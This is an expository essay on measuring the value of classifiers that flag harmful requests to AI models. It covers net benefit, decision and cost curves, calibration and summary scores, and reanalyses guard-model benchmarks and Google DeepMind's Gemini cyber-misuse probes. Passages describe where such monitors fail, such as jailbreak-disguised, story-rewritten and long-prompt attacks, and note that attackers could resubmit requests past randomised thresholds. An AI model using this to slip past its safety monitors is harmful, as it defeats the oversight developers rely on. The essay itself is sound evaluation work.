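$$\text{NB} = \pi\,\text{TPR} - \frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}{R} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

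Here *t* is the threshold probability, 1/(1+*R*), so the odds *t*/(1−*t*) equal 1/*R*. The formula gives Peirce's average profit per prediction, with a profit of 1 for each true positive and a loss of 1/*R* for each false positive. Vickers and Elkin brought it into medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a measure that accounted for what happens to patients but needed only the data used to test the model.

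Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) work through an example in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*. Of 100 men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. Doctors could biopsy all 100, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, 22 of whom have the cancer. Using the marker avoids 25 needless biopsies but misses three cancers. Suppose a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, and so would accept nine needless biopsies per cancer found, a cost ratio of 9. The net benefit of biopsying everyone is then 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 cancers per 100 men, and that of using the marker is 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, which is slightly worse. The marker would do better than biopsying everyone for a urologist who thought a missed cancer less than 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bad as a needless biopsy.

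For the invented classifier, the net benefit per million requests is as follows.

| Cost ratio | Threshold probability | Never-flag | Always-flag | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0 | −9,899 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0 | −900 | 89.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0 | 99.0 | 90.0 |

At a cost ratio of 100, the classifier's 1,000 false flags offset ten of the 90 harmful requests it caught, so it is as good as a classifier that caught 80 and made no false flags.

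Net benefit can also include the cost of running the classifier. Vickers and colleagues ask how many cases one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect, and subtract the reciprocal of that number. If checking a request costs a thousandth as much as a false flag, then at a cost ratio of 1,000 it is worth checking up to 1,000,000 requests to catch one harmful request. The net benefit then falls by one catch per million requests, to 88. At a cost ratio of 100, it falls by ten, to 70.

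If the existing policy is to refuse everything, as it might be in a narrow domain, it makes more sense to count the refusals that a classifier avoids. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends this version when the default is to treat everyone. The count is the difference in net benefit between the classifier and always-flag, multiplied by *R*. At a cost ratio of 1,000, using the classifier instead of always-flag is as good as answering 988,900 more harmless requests per million without missing any harmful ones. The ranking of the policies stays the same.

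### Decision curves and their axis

A decision curve plots net benefit on the vertical axis against threshold probability on the horizontal axis. To draw it, one picks a threshold probability, flags every case with a predicted probability at or above it, counts the true and false positives, computes the net benefit, and repeats this across the plausible range. The never-flag curve is a horizontal line at zero. The always-flag curve starts at the prevalence when the threshold probability is zero, because false flags then have zero weight. It crosses zero where the threshold probability equals the prevalence and keeps falling. A classifier is worth using wherever its curve is above both of these.

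In medicine the curves are usually easy to read. Vickers and colleagues plot thresholds up to 20% in the biopsy example, since they think no patient or doctor would require a higher risk of high-grade cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. For rare and grave harms, the relevant thresholds are too close to zero to read on the same axis. On a plot 10 centimetres wide that runs from 0% to 100%, all cost ratios above 100 fit into the leftmost millimetre. The always-flag line crosses zero a hundredth of a millimetre from the edge, and it crosses the classifier's line at a tenth of that distance. Stopping the axis at 20% makes these distances only five times larger.

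A logarithmic axis of cost ratios solves the problem by giving every factor of ten the same width. If the axis runs from 1 to 10,000,000 over 14 centimetres, each factor of ten takes up two centimetres, and the invented classifier's useful range takes up almost eight. The classifier's line crosses zero at a ratio of 11 and levels off just below 90 catches per million. The always-flag line rises steeply from far below zero, crosses zero at 9,999, crosses the classifier's line at 99,890, and levels off near 100. The vertical axis should stop a little below zero, because always-flag has a net benefit of about −999,800 per million at a cost ratio of 1.

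### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot that shows losses instead of benefits. In Drummond and Holte's cost curves, the horizontal axis combines prevalence with the cost ratio:

$$x = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)}$$

The denominator is the cost of getting every request wrong, and *x* is the part of that cost due to misses. The vertical axis shows the policy's expected cost as a share of the same worst case, which works out as

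$$y = (1-x)\,\text{FPR} + x\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

A classifier with a fixed threshold therefore plots as a straight line from its false positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The never-flag line rises from 0 to 1, and the always-flag line falls from 1 to 0. A useful classifier's line passes below the point where these two cross.

The invented classifier's line rises only from 0.001 to 0.1, and it is the lowest of the three for *x* between 0.001 and 0.91. Cost ratios of 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 fall at *x* = 0.09, 0.50 and 0.99. Rare events aren't squeezed into one corner of the plot, because the axis already accounts for prevalence. The plot also suits a developer who is unsure of the prevalence, since a tenfold error in the odds of harm moves *x* as far as a tenfold error in the cost ratio.

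A classifier with an adjustable threshold has one such line per setting. The lowest line at each point forms the lower envelope, which shows the classifier's cost if the developer always chooses the best setting.

Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, compare decision curves with a variant called the Brier curve. It has the threshold probability *t* on the horizontal axis, as a decision curve does, and it also flags every case whose predicted probability is at least *t*. The difference is in the units. A miss costs 2(1−*t*) and a false positive costs 2*t*, so that the two always add up to 2. The loss is

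$$\text{BC}(t) = 2\left[(1-t)\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + t\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\right]$$

Dividing by 2(1−*t*) gives π(1−TPR) plus the penalty for false positives that appears in net benefit. Subtracting the result from the prevalence gives net benefit itself:

$$\text{NB}(t) = \pi - \frac{\text{BC}(t)}{2(1-t)}$$

At any one threshold, π and *t* are the same for every classifier, so the one with the lowest Brier loss always has the highest net benefit. This doesn't carry over to comparisons between thresholds, because the divisor changes with *t*. Millard and Flach illustrate this with two models tested on 100 cases, half of them positive. At a threshold of 0.1, where misses matter more than false alarms, model B catches ten more positives than model A and makes the same number of false alarms. At 0.9, where false alarms matter more, B makes ten fewer false alarms and catches the same number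 of positives. The two improvements are symmetric, and each lowers Brier loss by 0.18. But net benefit rises by 0.10 at the lower threshold and 0.90 at the higher one, because a catch always counts as 1 while the weight on a false alarm increases to 9.

Millard and Flach call this an extreme example, and note that the discrepancy is smaller at the low thresholds typical of medicine. It almost vanishes for grave misuse. Between cost ratios of 100 and 1,000,000, the divisor 2(1−*t*) rises only from 1.98 to 2.00, so a developer can compare differences in net benefit across that range about as safely as differences in Brier loss. Both measures then assume that the harm of a miss is almost constant and the harm of a false flag varies, which may not match what the developer is unsure about.

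### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 1% of the requests it gives a 1% probability are harmful. Decision curves and Brier curves set the threshold as if the classifier's probabilities were correct, so poor calibration worsens both. It doesn't affect the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model would rank patients as well as before, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and might turn down a biopsy he needed.

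Overstated probabilities can also be enough to make a classifier worse than flagging nothing. Suppose that at a cost ratio of 100, a threshold of about 1% gives the invented classifier's usual error rates and a net benefit of 80 per million if the scores are calibrated. If the scores overstate the danger, the same threshold might flag far more requests and produce the 92% true positive rate and 1% false positive rate of the lower setting in the earlier comparison. The net benefit would then be 92 − 9,999/100, or about −8 per million, compared with 0 for flagging nothing.

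Millard and Flach propose adding another line to the decision curve, which shows the net benefit at each cost ratio if the developer chose the best setting for that ratio. The gap between this upper envelope and the ordinary curve is the net benefit that recalibration could add. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, 20% of them positive, the gap is large between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6. Two standard methods for closing it are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape that never falls.

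A developer can also ignore the probabilities, measure the true and false positive rates at each setting on labelled requests, and choose the setting with the highest net benefit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier theoretical work showed that choosing the best threshold this way amounts to recalibrating the model. Either approach needs labelled examples with scores near the threshold, and would need millions of them at a cost ratio of 1,000,000. For the gravest harms, the developer can compare a few settings whose error rates are measurable, but can't verify a probability at the threshold itself.

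### Relative value

Net benefit per million requests depends heavily on how many of them are harmful, so it is hard to tell a good result from a bad one. Weather forecasters use a measure with a fixed maximum, which comes from the cost-loss model. Flores and colleagues trace this model to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Suppose a road authority can spend *C* to grit the roads, and loses *L* if ice forms on ungritted roads. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss costs *L* − *C* more than gritting would have, so the cost ratio is (*L* − *C*)/*C*. The authority should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds *C*/*L*, which is the threshold probability.

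Relative value is the share of the possible improvement over the better trivial policy that a forecast achieves. A perfect classifier costs nothing in the terms used here, so

$$V = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{classifier}}}{\min(C_{\text{never}},\,C_{\text{always}})}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1, one that only matches the better trivial policy scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Drummond and Holte used the same measure.

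When never-flag is the cheaper of the two trivial policies, the formula becomes

$$V = \text{TPR} - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi R}\,\text{FPR}$$

and when always-flag is cheaper it becomes

$$V = (1-\text{FPR}) - \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi}\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

The first expression rises with *R* and the second falls, so relative value peaks where the two trivial policies have the same expected cost. At that point π*R* equals 1 − π, and both expressions reduce to TPR − FPR, which is Peirce's score. Peirce's score is therefore the highest relative value a classifier with fixed error rates can reach at any cost ratio. In the example, the peak is 0.899, at a cost ratio of 9,999.

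| Cost ratio | Better trivial policy | Relative value at the usual setting (90%, 0.1%) | Relative value at the lower threshold (92%, 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Never-flag | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | Never-flag | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 9,999 | Equal | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 50,000 | Always-flag | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | Always-flag | −9.0 | −7.0 |

The −9.0 means that the classifier's losses exceed those of always-flag by nine times always-flag's losses. Medical papers sometimes report a similar measure, net benefit divided by prevalence, called relative utility or standardised net benefit. Below a cost ratio of 9,999, it is identical to relative value. Above that, it still compares the classifier with never-flag, even though always-flag is now the better alternative. At a ratio of 1,000,000, the invented classifier has a high standardised net benefit of 0.90, but always-flag has 0.99.

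### What the usual summary scores reward

Developers often compare classifiers on a single measure. To test the common measures, suppose the invented classifier has a rival with two settings. The first setting catches 50% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the second catches 99% with a false positive rate of 2%. Both classifiers give calibrated probabilities. The table compares them at a prevalence of 0.01%, using the rival's better setting for any measure that depends on the setting.

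| Measure | Invented classifier | Rival | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.99 | Rival |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.07 | 0.03 | Invented |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Invented |
| Brier score, in millionths (lower is better) | 93 | 97 | Invented |
| Log loss, in millionths (lower is better) | 436 | 557 | Invented |
| Net benefit per million at *R* = 100 | 80 | 40 | Invented |
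| Net benefit per million at *R* = 1,000 | 89 | 79 | Invented |
| Net benefit per million at *R* = 10,000 | 90 | 97 | Rival |

The invented classifier is better at cost ratios up to about 2,110, and the rival is better above that. None of the five summary scores shows this crossover. AUC ranks the rival higher whatever the ratio, but at a ratio of 1,000 the rival's errors cost almost twice as much (the equivalent of about 21,000 false flags per million requests, against 11,000). The other four scores rank the invented classifier higher, which would mislead a developer whose cost ratio is 10,000.

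AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The rival earns its higher AUC from thresholds that flag at least 2% of harmless traffic. AUC also has costs built into it. Flores and colleagues restate a result by the statistician David Hand that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC is a linear function of the average loss over a range of thresholds, with the weight on each threshold determined by the classifier's own scores. The invented classifier gives 99.9% of requests a probability of about 0.001%, so 99.9% of the weight falls on a cost ratio of about 99,890, which is where it stops beating always-flag. For the rival, 98% of the weight falls on a ratio of about 980,000. The two AUCs therefore measure performance at different cost ratios that nobody chose.

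The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. The area under it depends mostly on what fraction of the highest-scoring requests are harmful. That makes it more sensitive than AUC to false flags when harm is rare, but a poor guide when catching a few more harmful requests is worth thousands of false flags.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). Flagging another batch of requests raises F1 if the share of harmful requests in the batch is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.15, the implied threshold probability is about 7.6%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 12. A classifier with a different F1 would imply a different ratio. F1 also can't show whether a classifier beats never-flag, because never-flag scores zero and any classifier that catches even one harmful request scores more. F1 also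 depends on the mix of requests. On a test set in which half the prompts were harmful, it would be 0.95 for the invented classifier and 0.985 for the rival, reversing their order in the table.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It equals the area under the Brier curve, so it averages the loss evenly over threshold probabilities from 0 to 1. About 99% of that interval corresponds to cost ratios below 100. This is why the invented classifier's score of 93 millionths is only 7% better than the 100 millionths from assigning every request a 0.01% probability, even though its relative value at a cost ratio of 1,000 is 0.89. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends reporting that constant-prevalence baseline, not comparing scores between populations,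 and adding a measure such as net benefit.

Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to what happened. Flores and colleagues explain that it weights losses evenly over the logarithm of the odds of the cost, so every factor of ten in the cost ratio counts equally, as on the logarithmic decision curve. By this measure, the invented classifier improves on the constant forecast by 57%. Log loss is the best suited of the five measures to rare and grave harms, but it sets no limits on the cost ratio and gives ratios below 1 as much weight as those above 1.

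### The dispute over the Brier score

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) show that the problem can arise in ordinary medical decisions. They imagine a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes needlessly is fairly harmless, so they use a threshold of 5%, which is equivalent to a cost ratio of 19. One test catches 95% of cases with a false positive rate of 50%, and another catches 50% with a false positive rate of 5%. Both have an AUC of 0.725.

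| | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive test (95%, 50%) | 0.725 | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Specific test (50%, 5%) | 0.725 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Calibrated model | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| Treat everyone | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test far above treating everyone, even though treating everyone is the better policy. The calibrated model has a higher AUC and a better Brier score than the sensitive test, but a lower net benefit. The Brier scores for the two tests treat a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, which no doctor would believe. Assel and colleagues also calculated the scores using the actual share of patients with each result who were ill. The gap between the tests narrowed, but the specific test still scored better, at 0.117 against 0.139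 for the sensitive test.

They found the same problem with miscalibration. A model that overstates every patient's risk has a worse Brier score than one that understates it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold. They conclude that the Brier score shouldn't determine whether doctors use a test. They don't reject it for other purposes, and say they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

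In reply, Flores and colleagues accept that averaging over every possible threshold is a mistake, and propose averaging over a plausible interval from *a* to *b* instead. Let *y* be the outcome and *s* the predicted probability, and let clip(·) raise any value below *a* to *a* and lower any value above *b* to *b*. The average Brier loss over the interval is then

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(s))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\big]\Big)$$

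Anyone who can compute a Brier score can compute this by doing it twice. (The theorem as printed leaves out a factor of two that appears in its proof, but this changes no ranking.)

For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the bounded score (lower is better) is 0.12 for the sensitive test, 0.18 for the specific test and 0.20 for treating everyone. Net benefit at 5% also favors the sensitive test over the specific one, but it ranks treating everyone above the specific test. Ranking treating everyone last is reasonable for the whole interval, because it has no net benefit by the time the threshold reaches 20%.

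The rest of the rerun is less convincing because the model labelled as well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than the one labelled as understating risk (0.15). That can't happen if the labels are right, since shifting a calibrated model's scores can only worsen its expected Brier score. Assel and colleagues also found the opposite order. The reply works for the two tests, but the rerun doesn't settle how bounded scores handle miscalibration.

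In a second example, Flores and colleagues used real patient data. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before doctors offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model to do well at thresholds near 2%. It was the worst of four models over all thresholds, with a Brier score of 0.042 against 0.026 for each of the others, but the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its bounded score was about 18% lower than theirs.

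### How researchers choose their scores

Flores and colleagues also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Among the papers on binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML (general machine learning) and 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy, while 78.8% at CHIL (health) reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss.

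A stronger model confirmed the overall pattern, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right. The figure for the Brier score is less certain, because the first model summarised each paper using a fixed list of measures that included neither the Brier score nor net benefit.

The same paper explains when ranking measures are appropriate. If a review team can read exactly 500 flagged requests a day, the developer has to pick the 500 most suspicious ones. The number of false flags is then 500 minus the number of catches, so net benefit, precision and the true positive rate all rise with the number of catches and rank classifiers identically whatever the cost ratio. Automatic refusals have no such quota. A developer can refuse every request that is dangerous enough, and the right number of refusals depends on the costs.

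### Averaging over a range of costs

A bounded Brier score would still be a bad choice for a developer whose cost ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000. It spreads its weight evenly over threshold probabilities, so about 90% falls on ratios between 100 and 1,000. Flores and colleagues also derive a bounded log loss, which fits this case better because it gives each factor of ten within the interval the same weight.

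Any average also depends on whether the developer holds fixed the harm of a miss or the harm of a false flag. Suppose the developer believes a miss is between 100 and 1,000,000 times as harmful as a false flag, considers every factor of ten in that range equally likely, and has to choose one classifier and one setting before learning more. If the harm of a miss is fixed, a false flag does 1/921 as much harm on average. The expected harm per million requests then equals that of 11 misses for the invented classifier, 23 for the rival at its second setting, 100 for never-flag and about 1,086 for always-flag.

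If the harm of a false flag is fixed and the harm of a miss is uncertain, a miss is as bad as 108,563 false flags on average, because the highest ratios dominate the average. The expected loss per million requests, measured in false flags, is now about 1,087,000 for the invented classifier, 999,900 for always-flag and about 129,000 for the rival. The invented classifier previously ranked first and now ranks behind always-flag, although the beliefs about the cost ratio are the same.

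Flores and colleagues state that their averages assume the cost of a false negative stays the same across scenarios. That may be reasonable for patients who agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. The assumption is harder to defend for a classifier meant to stop someone from making a weapon, where most of the uncertainty is about how much harm a false negative would do. A developer of such a classifier should hold the cost of a refusal fixed instead, and expect the result of the comparison to depend mainly on how high the plausible range for that harm extends.

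## Tests on fixed sets of labelled prompts

Developers usually estimate a classifier's error rates on a fixed set of prompts or responses that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. In many of these sets about half the examples are harmful, so the usual score, F1, is a poor guide to whether a classifier would beat flagging everything or nothing in real traffic. The true and false positive rates are more useful, but they can change a lot with the length and subject of the prompts. Many test sets are also too small to establish a false positive rate of 0.1%.

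### How much harm the test sets contain

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a classifier for model responses, uses six English test sets. Flagging every response in a set gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of responses that are harmful, so the F1 is 2π/(1+π).

| Test set | Responses | Harmful | F1 of always-flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 0.73 |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 0.71 |
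| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 0.67 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 0.65 |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% | 0.30 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 0.29 |

Some real models score lower than a classifier that flags everything. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so flagging every record scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

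Very different models can also get almost the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702 and wrongly flagged 3% of the safe records. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.70 because it caught nearly every unsafe record, but it wrongly flagged 96% of the safe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model gets right, separates them, with 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. It is Peirce's score rescaled so that flagging everything and flagging nothing both get 0.5.

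When harmful prompts are rare, flagging everything gives an F1 close to zero, but so do many useful classifiers. The invented classifier's F1 is 0.95 on a balanced test set, 0.90 if 1% of prompts are harmful, 0.62 if 0.1% are, and 0.15 in the example's traffic.

Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 implies a very different cost ratio in real traffic than on the test set. If the best F1 on a balanced set is 0.9, a prompt scoring exactly at the threshold has a 45% probability of being harmful, which is half the F1. In traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, only about 0.008% of requests with that score would be harmful, so the threshold suits a cost ratio of about 12,000. If a sixth of the test prompts were harmful and the best F1 were 0.8, the threshold would suit a ratio of about 3,000 in the same traffic. HaloGuard's developers chose their two thresholds on the benchmarks themselves.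 They used the same thresholds for all six sets, because in deployment there is no way to tell which set a request resembles, and they found that tuning for each set separately inflates the average F1 by about three points.

A reader can work out a classifier's false positive rate from its F1, its true positive rate and the numbers of harmful and harmless items in the test set. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives F1 and the true positive rate for several guard models, which are language models trained to classify harmful text. WildGuardTest has 282 harmful responses and 1,407 harmless ones. On this set, WildGuard-7B's F1 of 0.759 and true positive rate of 67.4% mean that it caught 190 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29 harmless ones. GuardReasoner-8B has a higher F1, 0.793, with 213 catches and 42 false flags. If real traffic resembled this test set except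 that only one response in 10,000 was harmful, WildGuard-7B would beat both flagging everything and flagging nothing at cost ratios from about 306 to 30,000, and GuardReasoner-8B from about 395 to 39,600. Despite its lower F1, WildGuard-7B would be the better of the two models at ratios up to about 1,130.

Prevalence can also differ between kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse each kind of harmful request by how common that kind is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If the harm per request is similar, a 1% failure rate matters much more for a common kind than for a rare one. But the gravest kinds of misuse can easily do enough harm per request to outweigh their rarity.

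### Google DeepMind's tests of cyber-misuse probes

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published unusually detailed error rates for classifiers meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts, and compared the probes with Gemini models that read and classify each prompt. These models cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probes. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers' requests look much like legitimate security work, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

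Four of the nine test sets contain only harmless prompts. Two of these consist of ordinary coding requests, which are either short or surrounded by whole code repositories. The long ones average more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other two sets contain hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look like attacks. Some ask how a famous breach happened, and others are long conversations about security that never turn malicious.

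The five attack sets contain short requests written or chosen by security experts, similar requests buried in long code, conversations that gradually become malicious, short attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

Every test set differs in some way from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds. The ordinary prompts in the test were all about coding, for instance, but none of those used to choose thresholds were. Except in one comparison, the data used to train the probes and choose their thresholds contained no long prompts. The researchers also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their requests matched training prompts.

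| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Selected probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts, false flags | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts, false flags | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Short hard negatives, false flags | 14.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Conversational hard negatives, false flags | 19.7% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 11.5% |
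| Short attacks, misses | 8.6% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, misses | 6.1% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Conversational attacks, misses | 13.5% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks, misses | 8.7% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, misses | 20.7% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 27.6% | 42.5% |

The two older designs, the mean linear probe and the attention probe, do reasonably well on short attacks but miss almost all the long ones. The mean linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so one malicious sentence has almost no effect on the average of 900,000 tokens. The attention probe takes a weighted average, which dilutes the signal in a similar way. The MultiMax probe avoids this by using only the highest-scoring tokens, but with so many tokens, a harmless one may well score high.

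The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The AlphaEvolve probe came from Google's system of the same name, which tried about 2,500 designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best.

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources. No classifier was best on all nine sets, and the best few probes were too close to rank. The researchers simulated repeating the process of training each design 100 times and keeping the best version. The selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of these simulations.

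### Scoring the trivial policies on the same metric

Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by combining the nine error rates into one weighted error. They report weights of 50 for false flags on ordinary prompts, 2 for false flags on hard negatives and 5 for misses. They say the first weight is large because attacks are rare and they want to almost never flag ordinary prompts.

The paper's formula applies these weights to each test set separately, but that doesn't reproduce the published errors. Averaging the error rates within each group of test sets first does:

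$$\text{Error} = \frac{50\times\text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\times\text{FPR}_{\text{hard}} + 5\times\text{miss rate}}{57}$$

The difference matters because there are five attack sets and only two sets in each of the other groups. Each attack set gets the same weight as a set of hard negatives, as if misses had a weight of 2 instead of 5.

The paper doesn't score flagging nothing or flagging everything, but both are easy to score with the formula. Never-flag misses every attack and makes no false flags, so its error is 5/57, or 8.8%. Always-flag has an error of 52/57, or 91.2%. The last column below gives each classifier's relative value, the share of never-flag's error that it removes.

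| Policy | Weighted error | Relative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.75 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.71 |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.70 |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.60 |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 0.30 |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 8.63% | 0.02 |
| Never-flag | 8.77% | 0 |
| MultiMax scoring on a probe trained with attention | 21.93% | −1.50 |
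| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 38.14% | −3.35 |
| Always-flag | 91.23% | −9.40 |

Two of the published probes do worse than never flagging any prompt, and a third is barely better. Applying the stated weights to each test set separately raises the error from never flagging to 19.4%. The two worst probes then have errors of 19.7% and 35.5%, so both are still worse.

An appendix gives results for an earlier version of the metric with a weight of 1 for misses, which Kramár and colleagues abandoned because it led to extremely high miss rates. Averaging within groups reproduces these errors too. With this weight, never-flag has an error of 1/53, or 1.9%, and five probes do worse, with errors from 2.3% to 12.0%. The best probe, at 0.87%, removes only a little over half of never-flag's error. How the probes compare with never-flag therefore depends heavily on the weight given to a miss.

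Long prompts explain most of the bad results. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads wrongly flags 82% of ordinary long prompts but only 1.1% of ordinary short ones. The metric gives both sets equal weight, even though few real requests include 900,000 tokens of code. Without the two long-prompt sets, the errors of the three weakest probes fall to between 2.9% and 3.5%, well below the error from never flagging. A developer could use such a probe for short prompts and something else for long ones.

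On ordinary short prompts and short attacks, the AlphaEvolve probe performs almost exactly like the invented classifier, with a false positive rate of about 0.1% and a true positive rate of 90.3%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, it would be useful at cost ratios from about 11 to about 103,000. On attacks rewritten as stories, the true positive rate falls to 72.4%, which lowers the upper limit to about 36,000. On long prompts, the false positive rate rises to 1.7%, which raises the lower limit to about 180.

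### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade in which a probe classifies most prompts and a Gemini model, instead of the human reviewer, classifies those the probe scores between two thresholds.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers first suppose that the Gemini model reads every prompt. They then return prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per call saved. Returning a prompt can reduce the error, since the probe is sometimes right when Gemini is wrong. Mixing two settings at random, as on an ROC curve, can achieve intermediate costs, but attackers could then resubmit a request until it got through.

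The lowest-error cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sends 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main figure, or about 3% according to an appendix. This cascade has a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade can match or beat Flash's error at about a fiftieth of its cost. The evidence for fewer errors is much weaker than the evidence for the cost saving, because the confidence intervals of most settings overlap. The cost in use would also depend on the traffic, since a service with many security questions would probably have more uncertain prompts than one used mostly for cover letters.

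### How many prompts a test needs

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes another cascade, which wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless prompts and missed six of 369 harmful ones. Its false positive rate on the test is 0.42%, but with only one false flag, the true rate could be as high as about 2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, this cascade would beat never-flag at cost ratios above 43 if the rate is 0.42%, but only above about 200 if it is 2%.

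The calculation is simplest when a classifier makes no false flags at all. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test with no false flags in 3,000 harmless prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 harmless prompts with no false flags. None of the six test sets in the first table has 3,000 harmless responses, so even a perfect result on any one of them couldn't confirm the invented classifier's false positive rate.

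Google DeepMind's set of ordinary short prompts is much larger, with 33,132 listed. A false-flag rate of 0.1% on that many prompts means about 33 false flags, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.14%. But there are only 812 ordinary long prompts, so the attention probe's measured rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.37%. The set of conversational hard negatives seems to contain only 61 conversations, since every published error rate for it is a multiple of 1/61.

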